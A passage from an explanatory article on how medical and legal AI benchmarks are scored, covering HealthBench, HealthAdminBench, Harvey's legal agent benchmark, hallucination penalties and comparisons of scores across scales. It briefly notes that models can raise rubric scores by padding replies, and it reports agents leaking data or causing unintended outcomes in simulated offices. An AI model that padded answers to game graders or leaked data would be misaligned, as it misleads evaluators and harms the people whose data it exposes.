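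The length penalty is also small compared with what a single sentence can earn. In the warfarin example, a 100-character sentence listing the signs of bleeding would lose about 0.6 points at the original HealthBench rate. If it met the criterion, it would earn 5/22 of the item, or about 23 points. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 3% chance of meeting such a criterion. The correction reduces the average advantage of long replies, but a model can still gain by mentioning everything the rubric might reward.

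Settings can also change these scores. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Astra's HealthBench scores from before that date are therefore wrong.

### Whether the original HealthBench has run its course

OpenAI believes the best models' scores on the original HealthBench are close to a *noise ceiling*, above which differences in score mostly reflect disputed criteria and grading mistakes. Disputed answers cause a similar problem in PubMedQA.

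The scores fit this view. In 2025, o3 had a raw score of 59.8 on HealthBench. Astra, a far more capable model released more than a year later, has 56.9. The grading setup may have changed in between, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows little progress. The five models in the Astra card are within 2.5 adjusted points of each other on HealthBench and within half a point on Consensus, but they are spread over 12.9 points on Professional.

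Scores would also stay flat if models had stopped getting better at talking to patients. OpenAI prefers the first explanation because improvements on Professional have been much better at predicting improvements on its other private, held-out tests. The card gives no figures for this, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Scores on Hard are more puzzling, since 36.6 is far below the maximum. Some of the gap is probably due to real difficulty. But choosing the conversations where models score lowest also selects for badly written rubrics, just as the MedQA questions that every model missed included many with doubtful answer keys.

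OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress at the frontier. Professional tests clinicians' tasks, so it suits a hospital choosing a tool for its doctors. It is less useful to a company that wants to advise the public. The original HealthBench is more relevant to that company because it has many conversations with laypeople, but it has become the least informative test.

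### Records, calculations and actions

Besides answering typed messages well, doctors and nurses have to search records, calculate doses and risks, and place orders.

MedHELM covers the widest range. Its team worked with 29 clinicians to sort 121 medical tasks into five categories, then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover them. In the first results, from 2025, models that are now old scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration and workflow, on a scale from 0 to 1. Medmarks, an open collection with a similar purpose, includes exam questions, medical calculations and extracting information from text. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models ranked at the top of both collections in spring 2026, and OpenAI cited this in response to the complaint that it tests its own models. That is a fair answer about rankings, because independent teams run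 both collections.

Calculations are easy to score because each has one right answer. For example, a standard formula for kidney function multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by weight in kilograms, divides by 72 times the level of creatinine in the blood, and multiplies by 0.85 for women. For a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5, the result is about 28. A model that leaves out the 0.85 gets 33. The dose of enoxaparin, a common blood thinner, changes at 30, so that error would give her the wrong dose. Checking the final number catches the error, but a rubric that gave points for choosing the formula and explaining it well might hardly lower the score.

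MedAgentBench tests how well a model acts in a simulated medical record system with 100 patients. Physicians wrote the 300 tasks, such as checking a patient's latest magnesium level and ordering a replacement dose if it is low. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes tasks that include retrieving data, ordering tests and prescribing. In the original results, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks, and a small open model, Mistral 7B, completed 4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its score is a starting point and weak evidence of how current agents perform.

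In MedAgentBench, the model requests data through a programming interface and gets it back in a tidy format, whereas a nurse has to find the right tab, read a scanned letter and notice the result that nobody flagged. HealthRex's *SimEHR* criticizes most medical AI tests for leaving out this work. It offers a simulated record system that an agent operates with clicks and keystrokes, working from screenshots. The system is still a preview with a demonstration task, and a benchmark is to follow.

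*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 135 administrative tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The agents worked in a simulated record system, two simulated insurers' websites and a simulated fax system. The best agent finished 36.3% of the tasks, according to Stanford Medicine's *The 1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026). Another agent got 82.8% of the individual steps right but finished a much smaller share of whole tasks.

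Compounding errors can help explain the gap. If an agent has an independent 82.8% chance of getting each of five steps right, it finishes the whole task about 39% of the time (0.828⁵). An insurer won't approve a request that is only four-fifths complete, so a clinic should ask vendors what share of whole tasks their agents finish. These results are from April 2026, and newer agents have probably improved on them.

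### OpenAI's tests of healthcare agents

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released agents that operate medical software by clicking and typing, and published tests of them the same day. In one use described in OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), an agent searches a patient's record for the information an insurer needs and enters it in the insurer's website so that the patient can get an MRI. OpenAI is developing such uses with Abridge, Ambience, Cigna Healthcare and CVS Health.

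Pennic (2026) reports in *HLTH26* that OpenAI tested its own models, at the highest reasoning setting, on clinical tasks that physicians had designed to imitate a busy inbox in a record system. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to read the notes on a child's fracture and the log of the child's weight, then draft ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver, cast-care advice, and a separate note for the chart. Independent reviewers rated 99% of Astra's work clinically safe across 325 tasks. In 93% of 646 assessments, physicians rated it "very helpful" or "extremely helpful".

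These are good results on realistic work, and much closer to a clinic than an exam question is. They still leave a fair amount of uncertainty about the rate of unsafe work. If 99% means that reviewers found about three unsafe tasks in 325, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.7%. A clinic that gave the agent 200 such messages a day would get about two unsafe drafts daily at a rate of 1%, and about five at the top of that range. (Ordinary messages may be easier than the test tasks, which would bring the numbers down.)

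Astra left the caregiver's instructions unsent and the chart note unsigned, so what happens to them depends on the next person to see them. The test therefore resembles a professional reviewing a draft more than an agent acting alone. Children's ibuprofen is dosed by weight, often at 10 mg per kilogram. An agent that read 44 pounds as 44 kilograms would write 440 mg instead of 200 mg. The instructions would look normal, and a nurse would catch the mistake only by checking the weight or knowing roughly what a child that size should take.

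OpenAI's other recent tests found similar rates. Before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to TechTarget. In September 2026, physicians assessed responses that drew on patients' records, for uses such as reviewing medications and handing a patient over to another team. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings were "safe", which leaves about 39 ratings of "unsafe". OpenAI organized all three tests, so they do not independently confirm one another.

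Agents can also do harm that a review of the medical content would miss, such as sending a record to the wrong place. The Astra card includes tests for such harm in simulated offices with email, web browsing and other everyday software. OpenAI designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and gave the agent a policy on when to stop and ask for approval. Astra still caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of all cases, and leaked data in 4.5% of the cases that tested for leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, had rates of 8.0% and 8.8%. The tasks were not medical and were much trickier than ordinary work, so these rates don't apply to a clinic. But a hospital that lets an agent send messages without approval would want the same kind of test on its own software.

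## Legal research and complete legal work products

LegalBench's question about Alice's bike includes the rule that decides it. In a real dispute, a lawyer has to find the rule, check that it is still in force and cite it so that a colleague or a judge can look it up. Clients also don't know everything they should ask. The owner of a software company may ask for a summary of its contracts before a sale, but she most needs to know that her largest customer can cancel if the company changes hands.

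Newer legal benchmarks test these skills by having models write exam essays, answers to research questions, and the memos and reports that lawyers call work product. Most use models as graders, as HealthBench does, but several give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in its rubric. Under that rule, a model can meet 94% of the criteria and still fail most tasks.

### Law exam essays

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023. The exams cover Swiss, European and international law, in German and English. They include 2,841 questions that need a written answer, each with a reference answer from the faculty.

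Three AI models grade every essay against the reference answer, and only the lowest score counts. Fan and colleagues chose the minimum because some graders are more lenient than others and may favor answers from their own model family. They had three legal experts score 50 answers from 0 to 10, and the experts differed from one another by 1.95 points on average. They compared each expert's score, and the AI grade, with the average of the other two experts' scores. The AI grade was closer to that average on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

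The best score in the *LEXam* results is 70.2 out of 100, from GPT-5, a 2025 model. Taking the lowest grade reduces every score, so 70.2 doesn't mean that 30% of the legal analysis was wrong.

LEXam also has multiple-choice questions, and a short list of options makes some of them much easier. In 385 of them, the model has to decide which of five statements are correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right combination 68.6% of the time when given four options, but only 35.6% of the time when given all 32 possible combinations, which required it to judge every statement correctly.

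Newer models have had uneven results on similar exams. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, reports scores of 76.4 for Claude Opus 5, 67.1 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 43.8 for the next-highest model. In the US, a group of law professors graded GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students in spring 2026 and gave it marks from A+ to B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). By some measures it did worse than o3 had a year earlier.

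Essay grades are noisy even when people assign them. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. A legal question can also have more than one good answer. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, but Nagl found no study testing whether AI graders follow this rule. A model being tested may therefore lose points for arguing a case differently from the professor.

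An exam also gives the student the relevant facts, already sorted. *LegalScope* (2026) studies whether exam skill carries over to real cases, and it lists LEXam among the benchmarks that don't test this.

### Finding and citing the law

Legal Research Bench, from Vals AI, tests whether a model can find the law on its own. It has 413 questions on US law (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026). Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each.

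In one sample question, a Virginia trucking company picks out two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys the trailers and leases them to the trucking company for 60 months. Four months after delivery the refrigeration fails, and then the manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops honoring its warranty. Under the lease, payments are due regardless of any defense. Can the trucking company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

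The answer to both is no, because this arrangement is a "finance lease", a term that doesn't appear in the question. Under Virginia's version of the UCC, a business with such a lease has to keep paying once it has accepted the goods, and its claim for the defects is against the manufacturer. A model has up to three hours to work this out, and it can search the web and a database of court decisions, and read and store what it finds.

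GPT-5.4 then grades the answer against a rubric with 9.4 criteria on average. To pass, an answer must meet all of them, and every link it cites must lead to the authority it names. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed the trailer question. Claude cited eight real authorities but missed one criterion, while Kimi met every criterion but cited nothing. A lawyer could still use either answer as a starting point, though with Kimi's she would have to find all the authorities herself.

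Before using GPT-5.4 as the grader, Drozdov and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three attorneys on 341 criteria. Its verdicts matched the attorneys' majority 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed among themselves 83.4% of the time. Its verdicts on whether a whole answer passed matched the majority 86.7% of the time.

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 42.9% of answers fully correct, although it earned 85.4% of the available points. By November 5, 2026, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) showed Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 55.77% (116 of 208 private questions) and three models tied for second with 55.29% (115 each).

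Many of the failures are serious. Among the thirteen models in the original study, about 41% of failed answers missed at least one criterion with the highest weight, which the attorneys gave to the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of all attempts, the answer met every criterion and failed only because of a bad citation.

Search tools account for most of the success. Without them, Opus 4.8 passed 8.7% of the questions. But searching more didn't make a model more accurate. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Opus 4.8, and passed 15.5%. Models passed 20.4% of the questions where authorities conflicted or several had to be combined, and 29.9% of the others.

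Results also differ by area of law. On the November leaderboard, the average across all models was 48.8% for health law and 15.9% for family law. The low family-law score is a warning for a company that wants to advise the public on divorce or custody, although the test has only 22 family-law questions.

Long rubrics are harder to pass in full. The thirteen models passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2% of those with thirteen or more.

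### From a partner's request to a graded memo

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has much longer rubrics. Harvey sells AI software to lawyers, and its valuation recently reached $11 billion, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey’s Launch of LAB* (2026). Harvey has a commercial interest in the results, though it's not obvious which results would suit it best. High scores would show that AI can do legal work, while low scores for general-purpose models would support buying a specialized product. Harvey has published the tasks and code, so outsiders can check them.

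The first version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, from May 2026, has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. Harvey started with real client matters and broke them into the tasks a partner would give an associate, a more junior lawyer. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) follows one task from request to grading.

A client plans to buy Crestview Software Solutions, a fictional company, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts have change-of-control clauses, which give the other party certain rights if the company changes owners. For example, a customer might be able to cancel, or the sale might require a supplier's consent.

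The task begins with a short request from a partner to review the deal documents, identify these clauses, assess the risk and recommend next steps. Requests in LAB average about fifty words and don't list the problems to look for.

The agent then gets a closed set of documents, meaning that everything it needs is in the folder. The folder holds eight important contracts, background on the deal, and other files that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent has to decide which files are relevant and notice when two contracts define "change of control" differently.

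Its output is a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo must include a summary, an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for each risk, and advice on reducing that risk.

A model grader then checks the memo against 57 pass-or-fail criteria, and the memo fails if it misses any of them. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents, and each has between four and nine criteria covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. One criterion requires the memo to point out that an exclusive license from a company called Pinnacle becomes non-exclusive after a sale. Others require the agent to total the financial exposure or build a timeline of the consents the buyer needs.

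This rubric is typical in length. The tasks Anthropic tested had from 23 to 194 criteria each, with a median of 56, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

LAB has grown since then. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* lists 1,749 tasks, including contract work for companies' in-house lawyers. *Recursa* (2026) describes another 250 tasks, also built by Harvey, in which the agent must search all 9,288 files of a fictional law firm. These tasks are closer to work at a real firm, where nobody gathers the relevant contracts in one folder beforehand.

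### Two scores for the same work

People report LAB results as a *criterion-pass rate*, which is the share of criteria that a model's work meets, or as an *all-pass rate*, which is the share of tasks in which the work meets every criterion. For Claude Opus 5, these are far apart:

| Tasks | Who ran the test | Criterion-pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,235 public tasks | Anthropic | 93.7% | 23.6% |
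| Held-out set | Harvey | 94.1% | 11.7% |

Compounding errors explain part of the gap, as they did for the agents on HealthAdminBench. If a model has an independent 94% chance of meeting each criterion, its chance of meeting all 56 in a typical task is:

0.94⁵⁶ ≈ 0.031, or about 3%

Opus 5 did much better than 3% on both sets. Variation in rubric length can't explain the public result, because at 94% per criterion, even the task with the fewest criteria (23) would have only about a 24% chance of a full pass, and most rubrics are far longer. So the misses must cluster, with the model meeting every criterion on some tasks and missing several on others. One would expect this if a model sometimes overlooks a whole document or issue. In the Crestview task, overlooking one issue could mean missing between four and nine criteria.

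Because Opus 5's misses cluster in some tasks, it completes more tasks perfectly than expected from its criterion-pass rate, and a law firm might learn which kinds of tasks those are. But the tasks it fails contain more misses than the overall average. If every task had 56 criteria, Opus 5 would miss about 3.5 per public task overall and about 4.6 per failed task.

The public all-pass rate is twice the held-out one even though the criterion-pass rates are nearly equal, which is harder to explain. The tasks differ, and so do the methods: Anthropic used its own harness with fewer tools and a single model grader, while Harvey averages the results of several graders. Contamination is a possible cause, because the public tasks are online, but it would normally raise the criterion-pass rate as well.

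Faulty criteria probably account for some of the gap. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120-task held-out set in a later revision. An unsolvable criterion makes its task impossible to pass. If the 17 were in 17 different tasks, no model could have passed more than 86% of tasks, yet the criterion-pass rate would have dropped by only about a quarter of a point. A task-pass rate of 23.6% would fall to about 20% under that limit, so most of the gap still needs another explanation.

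Mistakes by the model grader have a similar effect. If a grader wrongly rejects, at random, 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a perfect memo with 56 criteria passes only 57% of the time (0.99⁵⁶). Some of the failures on LAB are therefore probably grader errors, and an all-pass rate of 12% doesn't prove that 88% of the memos were defective. A grader can also wrongly accept criteria that a memo fails, which lets flawed work pass.

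Results from other runs vary widely with the model and its harness. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports all-pass rates from 0.16% to 11.99% on the 1,251 public tasks, using models that are now several months old.

Scores have risen quickly. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led on Harvey's held-out set in May 2026 with 7.1%, at about $51 per task. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's version of the held-out test with 27.08%, at about $11 per task, and met 96.3% of the criteria. The corrected rubrics and an improved harness contributed to the increase, so the models improved less than these figures suggest.

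In the May results, agents that checked and then revised their drafts had an all-pass rate 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference given that the best model's rate was 7.1%. Agents that never reviewed their drafts did 1.2 points worse.

### Whether one miss should fail a whole task

Harvey defends all-pass grading by comparing it with how partners review work. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful". A risk it misses could change the economics of the deal, force the team to redo the analysis before closing, or come to light after the client has bought the company. Vals AI uses the same rule for Legal Research Bench and adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may look sound while leaving out a critical point.

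One objection is that a lawyer could quickly fix a small miss. LAB's criteria cover severity ratings and formatting choices as well as facts and deadlines, so a memo can fail because it rates a risk "medium" instead of "high". A partner who disagreed could change the rating in seconds. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes the broader argument that performance doesn't have to reach 99.9%, because the tools are arguably already very useful when an experienced lawyer supervises them.

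The objection works best for mistakes that are visible on the page. The partner can question a wrong severity rating for the Pinnacle license when she reads the Crestview memo. But if the memo never mentions the license, she has to reread the contracts to discover the omission, which is the work she was trying to delegate.

The number of failures with only one miss also matters, because the estimate of 4.6 misses per failed task is an average that could come from many memos with one trivial miss and a few with twenty. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a near-pass rate for its version of LAB, which is the share of tasks in which the work misses at most one or two criteria. This rate is useful to a firm whose lawyers edit every draft, especially if the firm also measures how long the corrections take. A company that wants to send memos to clients without review needs the all-pass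 rate, and even 27% is far too low for that.

### No credit for made-up facts

A rubric lists what a memo should contain, so a grader can miss false statements that no criterion covers. Suppose a memo on Crestview covers all nine issues correctly but adds, with no supporting document, that the largest customer has already agreed to the sale. The memo could still meet all 57 criteria, even though the deal team might rely on that statement and never ask for the customer's consent.

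Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* deals with this by checking every piece of work against the task's documents. A hallucination is *material* if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a task with even one material hallucination gets no credit. Three models from different companies grade the work, and the benchmark averages their results. Artificial Analysis developed the check with Harvey, whose studies had found that hallucinations strongly affect which outputs lawyers prefer.

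The table compares results from late 2026 with those from Vals AI's version, which uses the held-out tasks but has no rule about hallucinations. The middle three columns come from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Criterion-pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | Score with the hallucination rule | Vals AI score, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | not listed |
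| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.5% | 0.05 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than any other model in the table, but it also averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scores less than half as high as Astra for Law, OpenAI's legal model. A buyer who chose by criterion-pass rate alone would pick Muse Spark and get the drafts that most need fact-checking.

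The two right-hand columns suggest that the rule lowers some models' scores substantially. The two GPT-6.2 models rarely hallucinate, and each model's scores on the two tests differ by about a point. Muse Wonder Full, Grok 4.7 and Qwen4 Max hallucinate much more, and they score between 9 and 12 points lower where the rule applies. Claude Fable 5.2 is an exception. It hallucinates about as often as Grok but scores slightly higher with the rule than without it. The tests use different harnesses and graders, and Vals AI warns against comparing their scores, so this is only a rough indication.

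These rankings are uncertain because the test has only 120 tasks. Astra for Law's score of 20.8% equals 25 full passes. Its standard error is about √(0.208 × 0.792 / 120) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 13% to 28%. GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 15.0%, and its interval is about 8% to 22%.

The 5.8-point lead amounts to seven tasks. As on MedQA, only the tasks that exactly one of the two models passed affect the lead. On Legal Research Bench, such questions made up 22% for the top two models in the original study. At the same share, there would be about 26 such tasks here, and a lead of seven would be only 1.4 standard errors (7 / √26). Astra for Law is probably better, but the result isn't conclusive.

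A law firm can learn even less from the scores for its own practice area. The test has five tasks in each area, so passing one more task raises a model's score in tax or bankruptcy by 20 percentage points.

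## Comparing scores reported on different scales

On Harvey's public legal tasks, Claude Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria and passed 23.6% of the tasks in full. Few readers would rank one model's criterion-pass rate against another's all-pass rate, because the labels are different. Readers are more likely to make a mistaken comparison when two scores share a label, such as "HealthBench Professional", but the companies that reported them used different graders or only one company deducted points for length.

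### What one point is worth

Claims about medical and legal AI use at least six kinds of score:

| Scale | Example | What one more point means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | MedQA | One more correct answer per 100 questions |
| Rubric fraction | HealthBench | Another 1% of the available points, from any mix of criteria |
| All-pass rate | Harvey's LAB | One more task per 100 with every criterion met |
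| Pairwise rating (Elo) | GDPval-AA | A very slightly better chance of winning a head-to-head comparison |
| Exam percentile | The bar exam | The model outscores another 1% of a particular group of people |
| Composite index | Artificial Analysis' healthcare index | Depends on which component improved |

The same progress can look small or large depending on the scale. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on the public legal tasks and passed 16.9% of the tasks in full. Opus 5, released about six weeks later, scored 1.7 points higher on criteria met and 6.7 points higher on tasks passed. Both gains reflect a drop of about a fifth in the share of missed criteria, from 8.0% to 6.3%.

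For a pairwise rating, a judge looks at two models' answers to the same task and picks the better one. The ratings, called *Elo* after the system used in chess, summarize many such choices. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the chance that A's answer wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On an Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a head-to-head comparison. Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 42 points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which implies that it would win 56% of the time.

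Elo ratings have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the reference model at 1,000 for AA-Briefcase (GPT-5.5) and at 1,600 for the current GDPval-AA (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). A rating of 1,500 is 500 points above the reference model on AA-Briefcase but 100 points below it on GDPval-AA. Elo also only ranks answers against each other, so a model can win a comparison even when both answers overlook a patient's penicillin allergy.

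### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on a test with four options. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy p will be about s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the standard correction:

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 60% then means different things on different tests:

- With four options, (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 47%.
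- With ten options, (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 56%.

The correction hardly changes scores near the top of the scale. With four options, 95% becomes 93.3%. Scores near the bottom can become negative. Command R+'s 2.65% on MedQA, where its answers were badly formatted, becomes about −30%.

Models seldom guess blindly, though. On the LEXam questions about combinations of correct statements, the correction lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 68.6% to 58.1% with four options, and from 35.6% to 33.5% with all 32. If blind guessing were the only difference, the two corrected scores would match. The remaining gap of about 25 points probably comes from elimination. A model that identifies one statement as false can rule out every option that includes it, which may leave only one option when there are just four.

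The formula also assumes that each option is equally likely to be correct. On a yes-or-no legal task where the answer is "No" 70% of the time, a program that always answers "No" scores 70%, and by the formula, it knows 40% of the answers.

### Two companies' scores on HealthBench Professional

Anthropic and OpenAI both published results on HealthBench Professional, the test of clinicians' tasks, in the second half of 2026. Each company ran its own models:

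| Model | Raw score | Length-adjusted score | Tested by | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.4 | 59.8 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 70.3 | 66.0 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |

Opus 5 leads Astra by 5.2 points on the raw score but trails it by 4.9 after the adjustment for length, because its replies are longer. The adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so Opus 5's loss of 13.6 points implies an average reply of about 6,600 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Astra's replies average 3,185 characters.

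Which score to use depends on who will read the reply. A doctor between appointments probably wants Astra's 500 words. Someone preparing a literature summary may be happy with 1,000, and then the raw score is the fairer one. (Neither score shows how Opus 5 would do if the doctor asked it to be brief. Anthropic ran the test without custom instructions, and the adjustment only subtracts points afterwards.)

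Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes it as the highest-scoring Claude model on this test, which is true of the raw scores. On the length-adjusted scale, however, Mythos 5 scores 6.2 points higher than Opus 5 and 1.3 points higher than Astra.

The graders are a bigger obstacle to comparing the scores. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's original version of the test uses GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting as the grader. Each company used a model related to its own to grade the replies. If one grader awarded an extra 5% of the positive points, scores would rise by about five points, the whole adjusted gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

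To measure the difference between the graders, someone would need to have both mark the same replies. Anthropic's June chart includes an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, but it reuses the 51.8 that OpenAI published from its own grader, so it can't be used to compare the two graders.

On the original HealthBench, Anthropic's length-adjusted score for the older Opus 4.8 is 59.3, one point above OpenAI's score for Astra. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 4.8 is almost eight points below Astra. Claude models may be better at talking to laypeople than at clinicians' tasks, but the pattern would look the same if OpenAI's grader for the original test, GPT-4.1, were stricter than Anthropic's.

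Artificial Analysis avoids most of these problems by running the models itself. Every model gets the same 525 conversations, with no system prompt and no tools, and answers each one four times. GPT-5.4 grades all the replies. The company publishes the raw score, the length-adjusted score and the average reply length, so a buyer can see whether a model leads because its replies are longer. Its runs are a better basis for ranking Opus 5 against Astra than the two companies' own figures.

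GPT-5.4 may still favor OpenAI's models, so the ranking would be safer if the same model also led under a Claude grader.

### Scores that change between reports

Astra's length-adjusted score on Professional rose from 63.4 to 64.7 in September, when OpenAI corrected its misconfigured runs. The model itself had not changed, but the 1.3-point increase halved the gap between Astra and Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 shows an even larger apparent gain, although the model did not change. Anthropic listed it at 66.0 on Professional in June and 70.3 in July. Neither system card explains the difference, but it is fairly clear from the captions that the June score is adjusted for length and the July score is raw. GPT-5.5's score in the June chart fits this reading, since 51.8 is its adjusted score and its raw score is 57.2. Opus 4.8's score also rose between the two cards, from 56.9 to 60.3.

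A reader who missed the change of scale could compare June's 66.0 for Mythos 5 with July's 73.4 for Opus 5 and wrongly conclude that the newer model is 7.4 points better. Opus 5 leads by 3.1 points on the raw scale but trails by 6.2 points on the adjusted scale.

Older models can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. A new model's gain over "GPT-5.5" can therefore depend on which version of GPT-5.5 the company used.

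### When a safeguard sends the question to another model

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners and sells Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers, programs that detect risky topics, including biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Requests from developers' own software are blocked unless the developer sets up this fallback.

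There are then three ways to score Fable 5 on a test. Let f be the share of questions that trigger a classifier, A the score on the other questions, and B the older model's score on the ones that trigger. With invented values of f = 5%, A = 66 and B = 57:

| Treatment of triggered questions | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The older model answers them | (1 − f)A + fB | 65.6 |
| They count as zero | (1 − f)A | 62.7 |
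| The tester leaves them out | A | 66.0 |

Each of these scores can be the right one for some users. When a question triggers a classifier, a patient using the app gets the older model's answer, so the score that includes those answers is the relevant one. A hospital whose developers never set up the fallback gets no answer, so it should use the score that counts those questions as zero. Excluding the questions is the hardest to defend, because they may be unusually difficult.

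How often Fable 5 falls back varies a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell back on 2% of GDPval-AA tasks, and Anthropic puts the average below 5% of sessions. On Terminal-Bench, a coding test, Fable 5 fell back on 20.9% of attempts and scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 stayed at or near the top of rankings when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored a record 53% with Opus 4.8 answering those. If the refusals had counted as failures, the score would have been between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 got right.

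Questions in medical benchmarks are more likely than those in legal ones to trigger a classifier. An infectious disease doctor's question about how a virus escapes a vaccine might trigger a biology classifier, while a question about a lease almost certainly wouldn't.

A score can also be listed under the wrong model. Anthropic's score of 66.0 on HealthBench Professional is for Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's classifiers, but LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists it under Fable 5. The two models' scores may well be close if few of the 525 conversations trigger the classifiers, but most of the leaderboard's readers can't use Mythos 5.

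### The bar exam percentile

A percentile compares a model with a group of people, so the same score can fall at a different percentile in a different group. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test most US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this score at around the 90th percentile, and the claim that AI had beaten 90% of would-be lawyers spread widely.

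Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), looked into who those 90% were. The figure seemed to rest on people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are there because they failed in July, and repeat candidates tend to score lower. Martínez kept the score of 298 and estimated its percentile in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
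|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | not estimated here |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result but found problems with how OpenAI's collaborators had graded the essays, so the right-hand column is less reliable than the middle one.

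GPT-4's score of 298 is still a pass in every state that uses the exam. But people who passed are the natural comparison for a claim about doing a lawyer's work, and GPT-4 was about average among them overall and near the bottom on essays, the part of the exam closest to that work. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentiles are no guide to current models, but any new percentile will also depend on which people the model is compared with and on which part of the test.

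### Composite indices

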